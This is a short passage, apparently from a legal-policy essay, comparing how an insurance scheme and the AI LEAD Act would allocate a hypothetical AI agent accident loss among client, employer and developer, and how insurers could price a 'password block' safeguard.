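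The insurance scheme ultimately divides the loss as the jury did, but it pays the client before anyone argues about fault. If the employer is insolvent, the insurer bears the $30,000 loss, alone or with the model company, whereas the client would bear it under several liability.

Under the AI LEAD Act, if the software firm went bankrupt, the employer could have to stand in for it and owe $60,000. That is twice what the jury would have assigned the employer, which could recover the money only through a claim against the bankrupt firm. The bill therefore protects users, whether careful or careless, only when the developer can pay.

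The insurer would also have a strong interest in the password block. At one accident per 20,000 tasks, it pays an average of $4.50 per task before any recovery. The block would cut that to 45 cents, so the insurer could offer the firm a discount of up to about $4 per task for adding the block, which costs 7 cents, or refuse to insure an agent without it.
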